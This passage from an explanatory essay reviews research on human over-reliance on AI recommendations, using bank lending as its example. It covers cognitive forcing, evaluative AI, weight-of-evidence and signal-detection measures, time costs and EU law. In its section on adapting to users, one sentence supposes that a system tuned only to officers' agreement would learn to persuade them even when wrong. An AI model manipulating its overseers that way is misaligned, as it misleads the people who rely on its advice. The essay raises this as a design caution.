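An applicant who gives up after a wrong refusal has made an error similar to over-reliance. The bank can't count these cases directly, but it can count how many challenges reveal missing or incorrect information and check a sample of unchallenged refusals for the same problems.

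### Making people think before they see the answer

Even a good explanation doesn't help an officer who doesn't read it. Warren and colleagues divide the remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the AI and its reliability and those that get people to consider the evidence themselves.

Cognitive forcing belongs to the second group. It interrupts quick judgements at the moment of decision, as checklists and diagnostic time-outs do in medicine. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions. In one, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they decided first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

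For each photograph of a meal, the 199 participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which was right 75 percent of the time, suggested which ingredient to replace and listed possible replacements, showing how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. Each person used two of the designs.

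| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient, AI wrong | — | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance from 64 to 48 percent when people chose which ingredient to replace, but they still did much worse than people who never saw the wrong suggestion. For the complete decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, which could be due to chance.

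Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time with forcing, compared with 72 percent when they saw the explanation immediately. With forcing, they seem to have rejected more good suggestions as well as more bad ones.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and preference, but these differences were not statistically significant. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A bank that chose the design its officers preferred could easily pick the one that led to the most over-reliance.

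Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly benefited people who enjoy hard thinking, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8 to 29 percent among people who enjoy hard thinking and from 9 to 26 percent among the rest. These gains were nearly the same. The groups differed more in the share who got the complete decision right, which rose from 2 to 11 percent in the first group and from 3 to 6 percent in the second. People who enjoy hard thinking also trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

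Forcing professionals to decide before they see an AI's advice may replace overreliance with underreliance. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, cite studies of radiologists who were less likely to use an AI's advice when they decided first, even though the AI was more accurate. Having the AI ask questions may be a gentler approach. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared several interfaces, questions from the AI made people more likely to follow its correct suggestions and less likely to follow its incorrect ones.

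### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) thinks that cognitive forcing doesn't go far enough. He imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to decide and defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and offers evidence for and against it, but never tells you what to decide. When Miller described them at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Most explainable AI behaves like Bluster, and cognitive forcing only delays its recommendation.

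Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, lets the user choose which possibilities to examine. In his example, a doctor must decide which of seven conditions explains a mark on the skin. The system highlights three likely ones, without choosing between them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the screen shows that the mark's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry and itchiness count against it. The doctor can then do the same for the other conditions. A dual explanation, by contrast, gives reasons for and against an answer the AI has already given.

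The argument for this design comes partly from research by Gary Klein and others, which found that experts tend to use intuition to narrow the choice to a few options and then look for evidence about each. Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better than those who fixed on one.

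Miller intends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions by people who have time to explore. He acknowledges that using it will probably take more mental effort and that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too.

Le and colleagues built a version using the weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly a fact x supports a hypothesis h:

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h) ]

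Suppose that 60 percent of borrowers who defaulted had large debts, compared with 20 percent of those who repaid. Large debts then have a weight of log 3, or about 1.10, in favour of default. If 45 percent of those who defaulted had steady jobs, compared with 90 percent of those who repaid, a steady job has a weight of log 0.5, or about −0.69. For an applicant with both, the weights add up to 0.41, so the odds of default are about 1.5 times what they would be without this information. Adding the weights assumes that debt and employment are independent within each group.

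In Le and colleagues' experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second saw only that evidence. The third saw evidence for and against all three prices, also without a recommendation.

| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence for the hidden recommendation | Evidence for every option |
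|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw evidence for every option agreed with far fewer wrong predictions than people who saw recommendations, and they took no longer to decide. They also estimated more accurately how likely each price was. But misleading evidence could still fool them. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and everyone chose it, although the true price was high.

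The result also depends on how often the model is right. If people behaved the same way when choosing between two options, evidence alone would produce more correct decisions than recommendations only if the model was right less than about 76 percent of the time. With a lending model that is right 90 percent of the time, loan officers would get about 77 decisions in 100 right with recommendations and 73 with evidence alone. Evaluative AI would then make sense only if accepting a wrong recommendation did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

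A second test, reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), asked people to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about them. Participants in the evaluative version could click to see evidence for and against, but they engaged with it only superficially, and their estimates were not significantly better than those of the other groups.

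Two differences between the experiments might explain the results. Le and colleagues displayed evidence from the start, while Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it. Le's task also had three options. With only two options, as in lending, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so a user can often guess what the AI would have recommended.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, studied how much evidence people require. They asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and some could only explore the AI's evidence. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people took 48.5 seconds per decision with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a simple recommendation.

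Benk and Miller measured each person's threshold with this formula from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to answer yes:

c = −½ × [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

H is the share of real themes that the person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A neutral person scores 0, and someone who demands more evidence before accepting a theme scores higher. For example, a person who accepts 30 percent of real themes and 5 percent of false ones scores 1.08.

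People who saw recommendations had thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than people working alone, while those who only explored evidence were close to people working alone. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. However, the baseline threshold was 1.16, which means people were very reluctant to say yes, so the recommendations moved them towards neutral. The shift would be more worrying at a bank whose officers already refuse too readily. If they began to require less evidence for a refusal, they might make as many mistakes as before but refuse more applicants who would have repaid.

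### Adapting to the user

Designers can reduce the burden of forcing by using it selectively. Buçinca and colleagues proposed but did not test a system that forces people to think only when this is likely to improve the decision, given the AI's uncertainty and the person's motivation. If the loan officer had to wait 30 seconds on each of 100 applications, the waits would add up to 50 minutes. Limiting them to the 20 self-employed applicants would reduce the total to 10 minutes and still cover six of the model's ten mistakes.

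Some evidence supports adapting what people are shown to each case. Kornowicz describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people always saw the AI's explanation but saw its recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right. Participants thought more independently and over-relied on the AI less.

Adapting to each officer is harder, because the bank has to know which kind of mistake the officer makes. An officer who accepts 95 recommendations out of 100 may be over-relying on the model or have good judgement. The bank could find out by occasionally asking officers to assess old applications with known outcomes. Officers who accept too much wrong advice could then get more cognitive forcing, and those who reject too much right advice could see more of the model's successes. A system that adapted only to how often officers agreed with it would learn to persuade them, even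 when it was wrong.

### The cost in time

Reading explanations can take time away from the task. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) tested four versions of an AI for breast cancer. Clinicians were more accurate with the AI than without it, but about 7 percentage points less accurate with the third and fourth versions than with the first. TUN's *Study*, a news article about research on clinicians reading cancer scans, reports that more detailed explanations slowed the clinicians down and drew their attention away from the images.

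Research on eye disease is less consistent. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency, accuracy and other aspects of their work. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), AI predictions without explanations shortened decisions. But in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists looking for diabetic eye disease were faster with explanations than with predictions alone. *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis* reports that AI help slowed novices, but adding maps of the relevant areas reduced the delay. Maps may save time by showing doctors where to look, whereas a list of scores gives them more to read.

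An explanation's format can affect how much effort it takes to use, even when it doesn't affect the decision. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, an experiment with 22 physicians, decision trees were associated with lower mental load and highlighted text with higher trust, but diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly. With so few physicians, the experiment could have missed a real difference in accuracy.

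A bank can compare the time spent reading explanations with the number of mistakes they prevent. If each explanation takes a minute to read and explanations prevent one mistake per 200 applications, avoiding each mistake takes 200 minutes of work. That may be worthwhile for mortgages but not for small loans.

### When something else would work better

Given such small benefits, a bank might do better to spend its money on training its officers, giving them feedback on their decisions or improving the model than on explanations. Adding an input for house sales, for example, would correct many of the related mistakes without officers having to notice them. Romeo and Conti conclude that the most promising way to reduce automation bias is to get users more engaged in checking.

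Some critics also question whether people should make the final decision. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that researchers should compare people who use an AI with the AI alone, which often does better. In the glaucoma study, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians, who were 51 percent accurate without AI, 58 percent with its predictions and 60 or 62 percent with explanations, depending on the type.

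These objections are strong when an explanation's only purpose is to improve an officer's decisions. But a bank can add an input for house sales only after someone discovers that it is missing, and explanations are one way to discover this. Miller also points out that people use explanations for regulation and scientific discovery, where there may be no recommendation to accept or reject.

The refused applicant needs reasons even if the model is highly accurate. A model that is right 99% of the time is still wrong about one applicant in a hundred, and that person can't correct a false record or report a missing fact without knowing what the decision was based on. Better training for the bank's officers doesn't meet this need, and neither does a persuasive explanation, which could lead the applicant to drop a justified complaint.

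### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for a bank to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also enable the people who oversee a system to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

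The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for all of this. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a separate chapter that kept the 2026 date, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems were also postponed.

Romeo and Conti, citing legal research by Ruschemeier and Hondrich, say the Act doesn't deal adequately with automation bias. The Act requires awareness of the problem but sets no limit on how often overseers may accept wrong advice, so a bank could comply without measuring over-reliance.

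They make the same criticism of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR gives people extra protection, including information about the logic involved, when a decision is based solely on automated processing. A bank could argue that its refusals fall outside this rule because a loan officer makes the final decision. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so the bank's argument weakens as its officers rely more on the model.
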